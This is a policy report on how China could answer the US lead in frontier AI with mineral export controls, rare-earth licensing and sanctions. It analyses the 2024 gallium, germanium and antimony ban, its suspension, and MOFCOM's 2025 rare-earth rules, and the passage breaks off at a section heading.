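# How China might use export controls, rare-earth restrictions and sanctions in response to a US lead in frontier AI

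## The American lead, the tools available and who decides in Beijing

The United States has the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and most of the advanced chips used to train them, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of those chips to China. China's government has its own economic tools. Chinese companies dominate the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. The government also controls access to a market where American chip firms want to sell, and it can punish foreign companies that do business in China. Since 2023 it has used all of these tools against the United States, sometimes in direct response to chip controls and sometimes in wider trade disputes. How it might use them next depends on how each tool affects each side and how much uncertainty the leaders in Beijing will accept.

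Chinese ministries publish their orders and some of their reasons, but leaders choose among options in closed meetings. Most claims about motive are therefore inferences by analysts.

### Why computing power matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running together in data centres for weeks or months. Engineers call this processing power compute. More compute has reliably produced better models, but each step up multiplies the cost. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

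Estimates of the American advantage in chips vary with what the analysts count. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and about 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. That threefold ratio understates the gap, because the American chips are also faster. *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, an essay by Chung that argues for tighter controls, puts the American stock of advanced chips at roughly ten times China's. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, compared the leading laboratories and found a 16-fold American advantage, including rented compute, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Some sources, including 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, now present that figure as a ratio between the two countries, which is a looser claim.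 The American developer Anthropic also spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

CSIS warned against reading too much into national chip totals, because China can keep up if one laboratory has enough chips in one place. In its paper, CSIS judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, about 100,000 GPUs, and could possibly follow to 300,000 or 500,000, but could not reach millions by improvising. If that is right, the chip controls hurt China more with each generation of models, and even if the Chinese government can tolerate them today, it may find that harder in 2030.

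### How far ahead the American models are

Most careful estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

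DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI combines such results by estimating each model's capability and each task's difficulty, and it models the chance of success as a logistic function of the difference between them. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times DeepSeek V4's. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

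The same dispute returned in July over Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It beat the leading American models in a test of website coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the US lead. A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, compared with an average of 20 for those models. The tests were preliminary and covered a narrow field, though one that governments care about.

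Some widely quoted figures make the gap between US and Chinese models look very small. Business Today (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. A 3% difference in score does not translate into any particular number of months, and models score close together on easy tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, and listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

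Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. All these comparisons use release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to publish quickly.

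The lead would probably be larger if Chinese developers could not learn from American models. They do so partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about half. ChinaTalk calls the evidence used to calibrate these figures scarce. Still, the estimate suggests that American companies could lengthen the lead by guarding access to their models, without any new chip rule.

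### What Washington restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the chip controls, at first targeted individual Chinese firms. In October 2022 it restricted the whole country's access to the computing hardware behind frontier AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the decisive shift. The rules cover chips above set performance thresholds, the machines that make them and related technical support. Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer, then made weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H800 on which DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models. BIS restricted those versions in 2023 and tightened the rules again in 2024. The controls now also cover the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and under the foreign direct product rule BIS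 claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Later disputes over Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips, build on these controls.

### How an export control works

To set up an export control, officials list goods and technologies, describing each closely enough for a customs officer to recognise it, for example by the purity of a metal or the speed of a chip. Many of the listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

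An exporter of a listed item must then obtain a licence before shipping. The authority can approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or leave it undecided, and it can change its practice from month to month without changing the law. In *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare*, Rao (2025) cites customs data on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. After China imposed controls, exports to some countries collapsed and then recovered, while exports to others did not recover. In practice, the authority can use a control that looks sweeping on paper to reduce exports or let them resume.

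The application also names the final buyer and the intended use. Officials check both and may demand a promise not to resell. In the process, they learn which foreign firms depend on which Chinese supplies.

Finally, a state may extend the control to trade between other countries. Such an extraterritorial rule usually applies only when the controlled content exceeds a certain share of a product's value. If the threshold is 10%, a German factory selling a €1,000 motor to Japan needs Beijing's permission when the controlled Chinese magnets inside cost €120, but not when they cost €80. A lower threshold brings more of the world's trade under the rule. China's Export Control Law of 2020 and its dual-use regulations of 2024 allow for such extraterritorial controls, and Rao shows that they closely copy the American system, including the foreign direct product rule.

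Unlike an export control on goods, a sanction applies to a named company or person, whatever the goods involved. China's sanctions can include visa refusals, frozen assets and bans on transactions. Through its Unreliable Entity List, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there. The American Entity List has features of both tools, since it is an export control that applies to listed organisations. The distinction matters to Beijing because a control on a metal affects every foreign buyer, including friendly ones, unless officials grant licences. A sanction can target a single firm, but the harm it does depends on how much that firm needs China.

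### The computing goods China could withhold

China is mostly the target of compute export controls. It has few advanced chips to withhold from others. CSIS projected about 1.9 million AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei over 2024 and 2025, and Chinese developers want them. American laboratories do not train on Huawei chips, so a Chinese ban on exporting them would affect third countries that might have bought them.

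China could more plausibly withhold its AI models. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax. Beijing could forbid the release of future models, or the transfer of training methods and other know-how, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. A ban would also conflict with the leadership's stated policy, since Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, called for open-source development at a conference in Shanghai in 2026.

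China is in a stronger position further up the supply chain, in gallium, germanium and the rare earths. These are chokepoints, steps that one country dominates and others cannot quickly replace. But controlling these materials is not the same as controlling compute, and a shortage of magnets would slow an American training run only indirectly, through many uncertain steps.

### Who decides

The Communist Party's top leaders, above all Xi and the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, make the final decisions. Party commissions prepare decisions across ministries. One of them, the Central Science and Technology Commission, dates from 2023. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads it, and the slimmed-down science ministry serves as its office. CSIS notes that Ding also heads the leading group on semiconductors and is the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee. It infers that Xi wanted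 technical expertise to guide chip policy, but no official has confirmed this.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations such as the dual-use rules of 2024. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has the most visible role, announcing controls, granting licences and running the Unreliable Entity List. With the Ministry of Science and Technology, it also keeps the catalogue of technologies that Chinese firms may not export freely. The Ministry of Justice reviews draft regulations, including those on countering foreign sanctions. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, runs security reviews that can shut a foreign chip out of important Chinese networks. Readers can see from a MOFCOM notice who signed a measure, but rarely who wanted it or argued against it.

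### Xi's 2020 speech on dependence

Xi gave the clearest high-level statement of the strategy in a speech to the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission on 10 April 2020. *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the text on 1 November, a day after Xinhua announced it in *Xi's article on China's medium- and long-term economic, social development strategy* (2020). Xi told the commission to extend China's lead in industries such as high-speed rail, new energy and communications equipment, and to make international production chains more dependent on China. According to the Chinese text, the purpose was to build a powerful capacity to retaliate against and deter foreigners who deliberately cut off supplies.

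Translations differ on this point. The journal's official English version, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (2021), uses the milder wording of deepening "China's involvement in global industrial chains", though it keeps the deterrent. The English text that CSIS publishes beside Xi's Chinese original errs in the opposite direction by basing China's deterrent on cutting off foreigners. Xi described a threat to be held in reserve in case others cut China off. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which also translated Xi (2020), interprets the passage the same way, as meaning that foreign dependence should dissuade other countries from trade wars with China.

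Xi also wanted at least one alternative source for every important product, and he condemned the "weaponization" of supply chains. Foreign governments could fairly reply that a deterrent built on dependence is a weapon. Xi gave the speech two and a half years before the American chip controls, so it cannot have been a response to them. He also left open when the deterrent should be used.

### Is the leadership risk-averse?

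Risk aversion means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average value. In an invented example, Washington imposes a new restriction. If Beijing accepts it, China loses $40 billion for certain. If Beijing retaliates, Washington is equally likely to back down, in which case China loses nothing, or to escalate, in which case China loses $76 billion. The average loss from retaliating is $38 billion, slightly less than the certain loss. A government that looks only at averages retaliates, while a risk-averse one accepts the restriction.

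Economists model this by giving large losses more than proportional weight. If a loss of L billion dollars causes L² units of pain, accepting causes 40², or 1,600, and retaliating causes half of 76², or 2,888. Such a government would accept a certain loss of up to about $54 billion, the square root of 2,888, to avoid the gamble.

Risk aversion can also lead a government to retaliate. Suppose that doing nothing carries a one-in-ten chance of a $500 billion disaster, while retaliating would certainly cost $55 billion. The average loss from doing nothing is lower, at $50 billion, but a risk-averse government would retaliate to avoid the chance of disaster. China's response therefore depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think an American lead in AI would be. Chan, an analyst, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide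 adoption than about a race to human-level AI.

The evidence that Beijing is cautious comes mostly from its past behaviour. China aimed its early sanctions at companies with little business in the country, many of them American arms makers, and it introduced its mineral controls in stages, starting with a few carefully chosen items. Rao attributes this to the leadership's reliance on both nationalism and economic growth for legitimacy, which gives it reason to respond strongly but also to limit the economic damage to China. A law on the books lets Beijing threaten retaliation without immediately suffering all the harm of carrying it out. Beijing had already seen the harm cruder methods could do when it shut the supermarkets of the Korean company Lotte in a dispute with South Korea over a missile-defence system, which unsettled foreign investors. In the 2020 speech, Xi also said that he preferred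 taking many precautions even if most proved unnecessary, although he was speaking of disaster stockpiles, not retaliation.

The main evidence on the other side is from October 2025. Three weeks before a planned meeting between Xi and President Trump, China announced rare-earth controls that covered foreign-made products, the first time it had invoked its extraterritorial provisions for such goods. The controls were widely seen as a response to Washington's "50% rule", which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms on its restricted lists. Beijing could not be sure how Trump would react. The two governments later suspended their rules for a year, and Rao interprets the Chinese controls as a show of leverage before the talks.

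None of this proves how Beijing feels about risk. A government comfortable with gambles would also start with the measures that would do it the least harm, and a risk-averse one might have taken the October gamble because it feared the 50% rule more than the consequences of acting. The safest interpretation is that Beijing avoids exposure when its own companies would suffer, and will take a large risk when it believes it has the stronger position.

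### Five questions for each case

The cases from 2023 to 2026 differ in goods, law and timing. Five questions make them comparable.

1. **Harm to US AI.** Did the measure slow the training or use of American models, or did the damage land elsewhere, on carmakers for instance?
2. **Harm to China.** What did Chinese exporters, chip buyers and AI developers lose, and did foreign investors take fright?
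3. **Likely retaliation.** What could Washington and its allies do in return? China still depends on foreign chips and chipmaking machines, so this can outweigh the direct cost.
4. **Reversibility.** Could officials suspend the measure quickly and without embarrassment? Lifting an order takes a day, while a customer who has signed with another supplier may never come back.
5. **How long the leverage lasts.** How soon can buyers find new mines, substitutes or smuggling routes? Each use of a chokepoint gives them a reason to start looking.

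## Banning gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States

Between 2023 and 2025, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export gallium, germanium and antimony, banned their sale to the United States, and then suspended the ban. The ban came one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, making it China's most direct response to them.

### From licences to a ban

On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. The rule applied to every destination and covered eight gallium and six germanium products, according to *China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. MOFCOM did not mention chips. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, wrote in TIME that summer that the rule was "undoubtedly" China's reply to the October 2022 US chip controls, and he interpreted it as a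 warning.

Graphite followed on 20 October 2023 and antimony on 15 August 2024, according to the trade database Global Trade Alert. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) argues that officials used the licences mainly to find out who bought what and which industries would suffer.

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. MOFCOM replied the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which has two clauses. The first bars exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. The second "in principle" bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the United States. This second ban did not cover graphite, but officials were to check its American buyers more strictly. The notice also makes anyone in any country liable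 for passing these Chinese goods to an American buyer in breach of the two clauses.

China had never before explicitly targeted the United States with a mineral restriction or banned re-export there through third countries, according to Caixin's *Beijing’s Ban on Mineral Exports to U.S. Leaves Traders Scrambling* (2025). MOFCOM's spokesperson cited national security and non-proliferation, and complained that Washington was harming companies and disrupting supply chains, the state-owned Global Times reported. The timing is the best evidence that Beijing was retaliating. China responded to Washington within a day, which Carnegie's analysts note neither side had done before. It could act this quickly partly because the metals already required export licences and new dual-use regulations had taken effect on 1 December.

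### What the metals do, and how much AI needs

AI processors are made of silicon, but gallium goes into the parts around them, usually as gallium arsenide or gallium nitride. Electrons move quickly through gallium arsenide, which suits it to radio amplifiers and lasers. Gallium nitride switches faster than silicon and withstands higher voltages, so engineers use it in power converters. In *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, Schnebele (2026) finds no effective substitute for either compound in many defence applications.

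The main American use of germanium is in optical fibre. Manufacturers add it to the glass core to raise the refractive index, which keeps the light inside. Germanium also transmits infrared light, which makes it good for thermal-imaging lenses, and it serves as the base for solar cells on satellites. Antimony has less to do with computing. *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026) attributes 49% of American use to flame retardants and other metal products, and 40% to lead alloys and ammunition. Antimony is also used in night-vision equipment.

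The USGS publishes no separate figure for AI data centres. Schnebele lists high-performance computers among the uses of gallium circuits, and Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, lists data networking among the uses of fibre, but neither gives a quantity. The markets are small. In 2025 the United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal, $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers and $66 million of germanium metal and dioxide. A company building data centres could pay several times the old price for its share of these metals with little effect on its budget, but it would have a problem if a supplier of lasers or power components could not get the metal at all.

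China's share of supply varies widely between the three. It produced about 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, 99% of the world total, while Japan and Russia together produced nine tonnes. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium ore, and plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan had stopped recovering it by 2016. China's share of germanium is about 60%. It mined 40,000 of the world's 110,000 tonnes of antimony in 2025, and Russia and Tajikistan supplied most of the rest. But two-thirds of the antimony oxide that the United States imported from 2021 to 2024 came from China.

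### Higher prices and new routes

All three metals became much more expensive, but American imports did not fall across the board.

| Metal | Average price, 2023 | Average price, 2025 | US imports, 2024 | US imports, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $365 per kg | $580 per kg | 11 tonnes (metal) | 25 tonnes (metal) |
| Germanium | $1,392 per kg | $4,100 per kg | 21 tonnes (metal), 11 tonnes (dioxide) | 7 tonnes (metal), 17 tonnes (dioxide) |
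| Antimony | $5.49 per lb | $25 per lb | 24,000 tonnes (oxide) | 39,000 tonnes (oxide) |

These USGS figures come from Schnebele, Tolcin and Klochko, and the 2025 figures are estimates. The gallium price is the average value of US imports, the germanium price is for metal in Europe, and the antimony price is a trade-press average.

Much of the disruption came before the ban, from export licensing. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), because exporters had to name a committed final user and dealers abroad could not rebuild their stocks. When the ban was imposed, Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS told Inside Trade that the United States had received no gallium or germanium metal from China for a year, and that its antimony imports from China had dropped 97% since licensing began. If so, the ban had little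 direct trade left to stop. Tolcin nevertheless attributes the 67% fall in germanium metal imports in 2025 to the ban. Buyers may also have been using up stocks, since they had imported unusually large amounts in the previous two years.

The licence requirements also affected countries outside the dispute. In the first nine months of each year, China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in 2023, 18.8 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025. Russia took the largest share in 2025, at 28%, followed by Belgium and Germany.

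Chinese antimony still reached the United States through third countries. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, nearly as much as, or more than, in the previous three years combined, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Magzter. Both countries meanwhile became leading markets for Chinese antimony. Thai Unipet Industries, a Thai subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, according to Firstpost's copy of the investigation.

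An importer named Parker described to Reuters how the metal is smuggled out of China. Buying agents there obtain it from producers, and a shipping company sends it through another Asian country under labels such as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker wanted to import 500 kilograms regularly, but large consignments attract attention and Chinese logistics firms had become very careful. Smuggling on this scale can keep a small manufacturer going, but it is a poor basis for planning a factory.

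American imports of gallium more than doubled while China was exporting hardly any, which is harder to explain. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* traces part of these imports to suppliers that produce little or no primary gallium but can recycle it from chipmaking waste, mainly Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. Some of the metal may be Chinese gallium shipped through these places. The recycled gallium also came from China originally, so these suppliers give American buyers more time but do not make them independent of China.

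Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, conclude that the controls failed because American consumption did not fall, even though prices rose. For gallium they rely on consumption reported by American companies, which was 18.7 tonnes in 2024 and 19 tonnes in 2025. They treat this figure as including the gallium in wafers, but it cannot include all of it. The 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers imported in 2025 contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, since gallium makes up just under half the compound's weight.

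Wafer imports had fallen by 74% since 2022, but China's controls explain only part of that. China supplied under 5% of American wafer imports before the controls, and most of the fall came in 2023, when total imports were 163 tonnes. At the 2022 pace, the US would have imported about 247 tonnes in the seven months before licensing began, so the decline must have started before then. Kumar and Kotasthane are probably right that no general shortage occurred, but their consumption figure does not prove it. For germanium they have no recent consumption figure and infer resilience from stocks, recycling and the rise in dioxide imports.

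### The USGS estimate of a full ban

Two weeks before the ban, USGS (2024) said that a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports could cut US GDP by $3.4 billion. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) calculated that figure in two stages.

They first worked out how much metal would remain outside China and at what price. From past prices and sales they estimated that a 10% rise in the gallium price leads buyers to purchase about 5% less and producers to supply about 4% more. China's net exports were 159 tonnes in 2022. Without them, after allowing for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere, the price settles at about 2.6 times its old level. The demand formula then gives the quantity:

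new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^−0.53 = 2.6^−0.53 ≈ 0.60

The world outside China would therefore have about 40% less gallium. It would have only 5.5% less germanium, and its price would rise 26%, because other countries produce more germanium and hold larger stocks. Those stocks alone could replace up to 58% of China's net germanium exports for a year.

The second stage uses an input-output table, which records what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. The researchers estimated how much of each industry's output contains the metal. They then computed the pattern of production that differs least from the original while using no more metal than is available. Lost output in one industry reduces orders in others, and the sum of the losses is the fall in GDP.

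Cutting off gallium alone would cost the United States $3.1 billion in the central estimate, or about 0.013% of GDP, compared with $0.4 billion for germanium alone. Nearly half the gallium loss falls on semiconductor makers. Higher prices cause only 6% of it, since a chip is worth far more than the gallium inside, and the rest comes from chips that manufacturers cannot make. The combined loss from both metals ranges from $1.7 billion under more favourable assumptions to $9 billion under less favourable ones.

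This calculation assumes that China stops selling to the whole world for a year, whereas the December 2024 ban covered only the United States and left room for rerouting. It also leaves out foreign-made devices that contain the metals, so it could miss some of the harm to a data centre that buys components from Asia. Prices did not follow the forecast either. American importers paid about a third more for gallium in 2025 than in 2022, far less than the model's increase, while the European germanium price more than tripled over the same period. Average prices mix different grades and reflect growing demand, so this is a rough test, but it suggests that germanium supplies were less secure than the researchers assumed.

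### Did Washington have the upper hand?

In his 2023 article, Allen explained why the Biden administration believed it had "escalation dominance", the ability to win each further round of a dispute. He wrote that China could hurt the United States and its allies, "but only by hurting themselves even more". Other countries could mine or recover gallium and germanium if they were willing to pay, while China was decades behind in chipmaking machines. Restricting minerals would also drive customers away from Chinese suppliers in general.

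The direct costs do not support him. China's net exports in 2022 were 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium, worth roughly $115 million at that year's prices. Even a worldwide halt would therefore have cost Chinese exporters about one-thirtieth of the American loss in the USGS estimate. Export sales and GDP are different measures, and wafers and compounds sell for more than raw metal, but adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close the gap. A ban on exports to one country costs even less, because exporters can sell to other buyers at higher prices.

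Allen was also too confident about replacement. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but China still produced 99% of primary gallium in 2025. The United States has produced none since 1987. A Tennessee mine whose zinc ore contained germanium stopped work in November 2023, three months after licensing began, and had not reopened two years later. The obstacle is economic rather than geological, because investors hesitate to build a plant for such a small market when China can lower prices and ruin them. Kumar and Kotasthane therefore expect alternatives to need state help, such as subsidies or guaranteed minimum prices.

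Allen's argument holds up better on what China could gain. The 2023 licences did not deter Washington from tightening its chip rules later that year and again in December 2024. The ban made American buyers pay more, but neither the USGS nor Kumar and Kotasthane report that it delayed an AI data centre or a training run. Kumar and Kotasthane explain the imbalance by how each side became dominant. China leads in gallium because it produces cheaply, so a competitor can enter if prices stay high or a government pays the difference. A competitor in advanced chipmaking machines would also need skills that money alone cannot buy. On this evidence, neither government had the upper hand in every respect, because Beijing could impose costs at little expense to itself and Washington could absorb them. A restriction on rare earths, which Allen expected to hurt far more, would be a stronger test of his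 view.

### Why suspend a ban instead of repealing it

On 9 November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, MOFCOM issued Announcement 72, which suspended the second clause of the 2024 notice until 27 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US*, 2025). The suspension lifted the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, along with the stricter graphite checks. MOFCOM has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

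China never suspended the first clause, which forbids exports to the American military and for military uses. Exporters also still need a licence for every shipment of the controlled metals to any country. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation in Washington, told the American broadcaster VOA that Beijing had suspended restrictions specific to the United States but kept its export-control system.

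China's exports of wrought germanium in December 2025, the first full month after it suspended the ban, were 69% lower than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026). Slow licensing could explain the drop, but so could low stocks or high prices deterring customers. Outsiders cannot tell these causes apart, so officials could delay licences and plausibly deny it.

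No Chinese official has explained why Beijing suspended the ban instead of repealing it, but suspension has clear advantages for a cautious government. Chinese companies can apply to sell again, and Beijing can present the step as a concession. If talks fail, the ban returns when the suspension expires, so officials need not draft a new measure or choose when to escalate. The approaching expiry also gives Washington a reason to keep talking. Arms makers, who have the fewest substitutes, remain cut off during the suspension.

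Suspending a ban can also discourage competitors. A mine or refinery takes years to pay for itself, and its owners have to guess whether high prices will last after the next agreement. Antimony peaked at $27.50 per pound in June 2025 and fell to $20.30 by November. Langford, writing in the trade press, puts the further drop in North American prices at about 22% in the first half of 2026. New supply and weaker demand may explain part of the decline, and nothing shows that Beijing planned it.

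The threat still weakens with time, because American buyers and officials now plan for the ban's return. The US government has awarded $29.9 million for a plant in Louisiana to recover gallium from industrial waste. A company in Idaho has started building an antimony mine, with a conditional award of $80 million. In January 2026 the Pentagon put $18.1 million into the refiner 5N Plus, according to Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications*. The company plans to raise its germanium refining capacity in Utah sevenfold, to 20 tonnes a year. That is nearly three times the germanium metal the United States imported in 2025, although 5N Plus will have to find enough raw material outside China. American gallium production has not advanced beyond research grants and demonstration plants, so a renewed ban would disrupt gallium supplies the longest.

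## Rare-earth licensing and the suspended global rule of October 2025

China's controls on rare earths hurt foreign manufacturers far more than its ban on gallium did. In April 2025 MOFCOM began requiring licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks carmakers outside China were cutting production. The wider controls it announced in October never fully took effect. The April licensing requirement stayed in force and accounts for most of the shortages of 2026.

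### Why refining is the chokepoint

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Their most important use is in permanent magnets. Neodymium-iron-boron magnets are the strongest commercially available, and adding a little dysprosium or terbium lets them work at high temperatures, such as those in electric car motors. Samarium-cobalt magnets withstand even more heat, which suits them to missiles and aircraft. In hard disk drives, neodymium magnets move the arm that reads and writes data.

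Chip factories also need small amounts of rare earths. Chris Miller, a Tufts University professor who wrote a history of the chip industry, said in *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025) that the chip industry's rare-earth magnets are mostly in the machines that make chips. Some factories also use rare earths in sputtering targets, blocks of material that a machine bombards with ions so that atoms break off and form a thin film on the wafer.

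Yttrium protects chipmaking machines. An etching machine carves patterns with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also eats into the machine's parts. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* that manufacturers coat these parts with yttrium oxide because particles that flake off can ruin a chip. Related coatings insulate the turbine blades in jet engines and gas-fired power stations.

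China accounts for roughly 70% of rare-earth production, according to an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Corporate Japan’s rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, but its share is larger at later stages of the supply chain. It makes more than 90% of rare-earth magnets, according to Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). The consultancy CRU estimates that it also has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium. These metals occur mixed together in the ore and react almost identically, so refiners must repeat the separation step many times to get a pure product. Myanmar mines heavy rare earths but has long sent its ore to China for separation. A new mine outside China does little for foreign buyers unless someone also builds a refinery.

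### The April 2025 licences

MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) took effect on 4 April, the day it appeared. It covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and applies to exports to every country. The text cites national security and non-proliferation. Bloomberg describes the controls as a response to President Trump's tariffs.

The Chinese seller applies for the licence and must show that the metal is for civilian use. The Jakarta Post's *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (2026) argues that this requirement lets Beijing single out particular countries and companies. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear that a buyer will resell the goods to a restricted user.

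China controls exports of neodymium magnets only if they contain dysprosium or terbium. But exporters must state on the customs declaration whether their goods are controlled. If customs officers doubt the answer, they hold the shipment until they resolve the question, so makers of uncontrolled magnets can face delays too.

Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and carmakers around the world had to cut production, according to Telegraph India's *China’s rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025). Exports recovered from June to August after China reached trade deals with the United States and the European Union. Around the time of the US-China talks in London, Washington had put temporary controls on aircraft-related goods and chip-design software, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Washington's most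 visible concession was lifting those controls. If that was the bargain, Washington secured magnets by lifting restrictions it had only just imposed, and it kept its controls on AI chips.

### What the October rule covered

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM issued six announcements. They added five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials and superhard materials to the control list, and restricted the export of Chinese know-how in mining, refining and magnet-making. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to obtain Chinese licences for trade between other countries. Until then the Chinese government had not made clear how it would use its extraterritorial powers, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025).

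From 1 December, a company outside China would have needed a licence to export:

- foreign-made magnets and sputtering targets of the listed types, and components containing such magnets, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value;
- listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling, however little Chinese metal they contained.

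The notice also required a licence to re-export listed items that came from China in the first place, and this part applied immediately.

The 0.1% threshold is so low that a €1,000 motor would have reached it with €1 of listed Chinese metal inside. The calculation includes only the value of the rare earths, not of the magnet made from them, but a high-temperature magnet could easily contain €1 worth.

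Under the notice, officials were also to refuse, in principle, all exports to foreign military users and to companies on China's control lists, including affiliates in which a listed company held 50% or more. They were to review applications case by case if the goods were for research on AI with potential military uses, or for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials to produce either.

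Processors labelled 14-nanometre date from the mid-2010s, so this category included practically every AI chip on sale. Layer counts describe flash memory, which data centres use for storage, not the high-bandwidth memory attached to AI processors. The newsletter Geopolitechs found the wording almost identical to the core of the American chip rules.

Case-by-case review would have given Beijing more flexibility than a ban. Officials could have approved a Korean memory maker's magnets within days and left an American rival's application unanswered for months. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls were limited in scope and promised easier licensing, according to CLS Fintech's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). Miller told Swanson and Tobin of the New York Times that the controls could have "extraordinarily broad" implications and affect almost all semiconductors. The list of controlled items was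 short, but those items are used in a great many machines.

### One chipmaking machine under the rule

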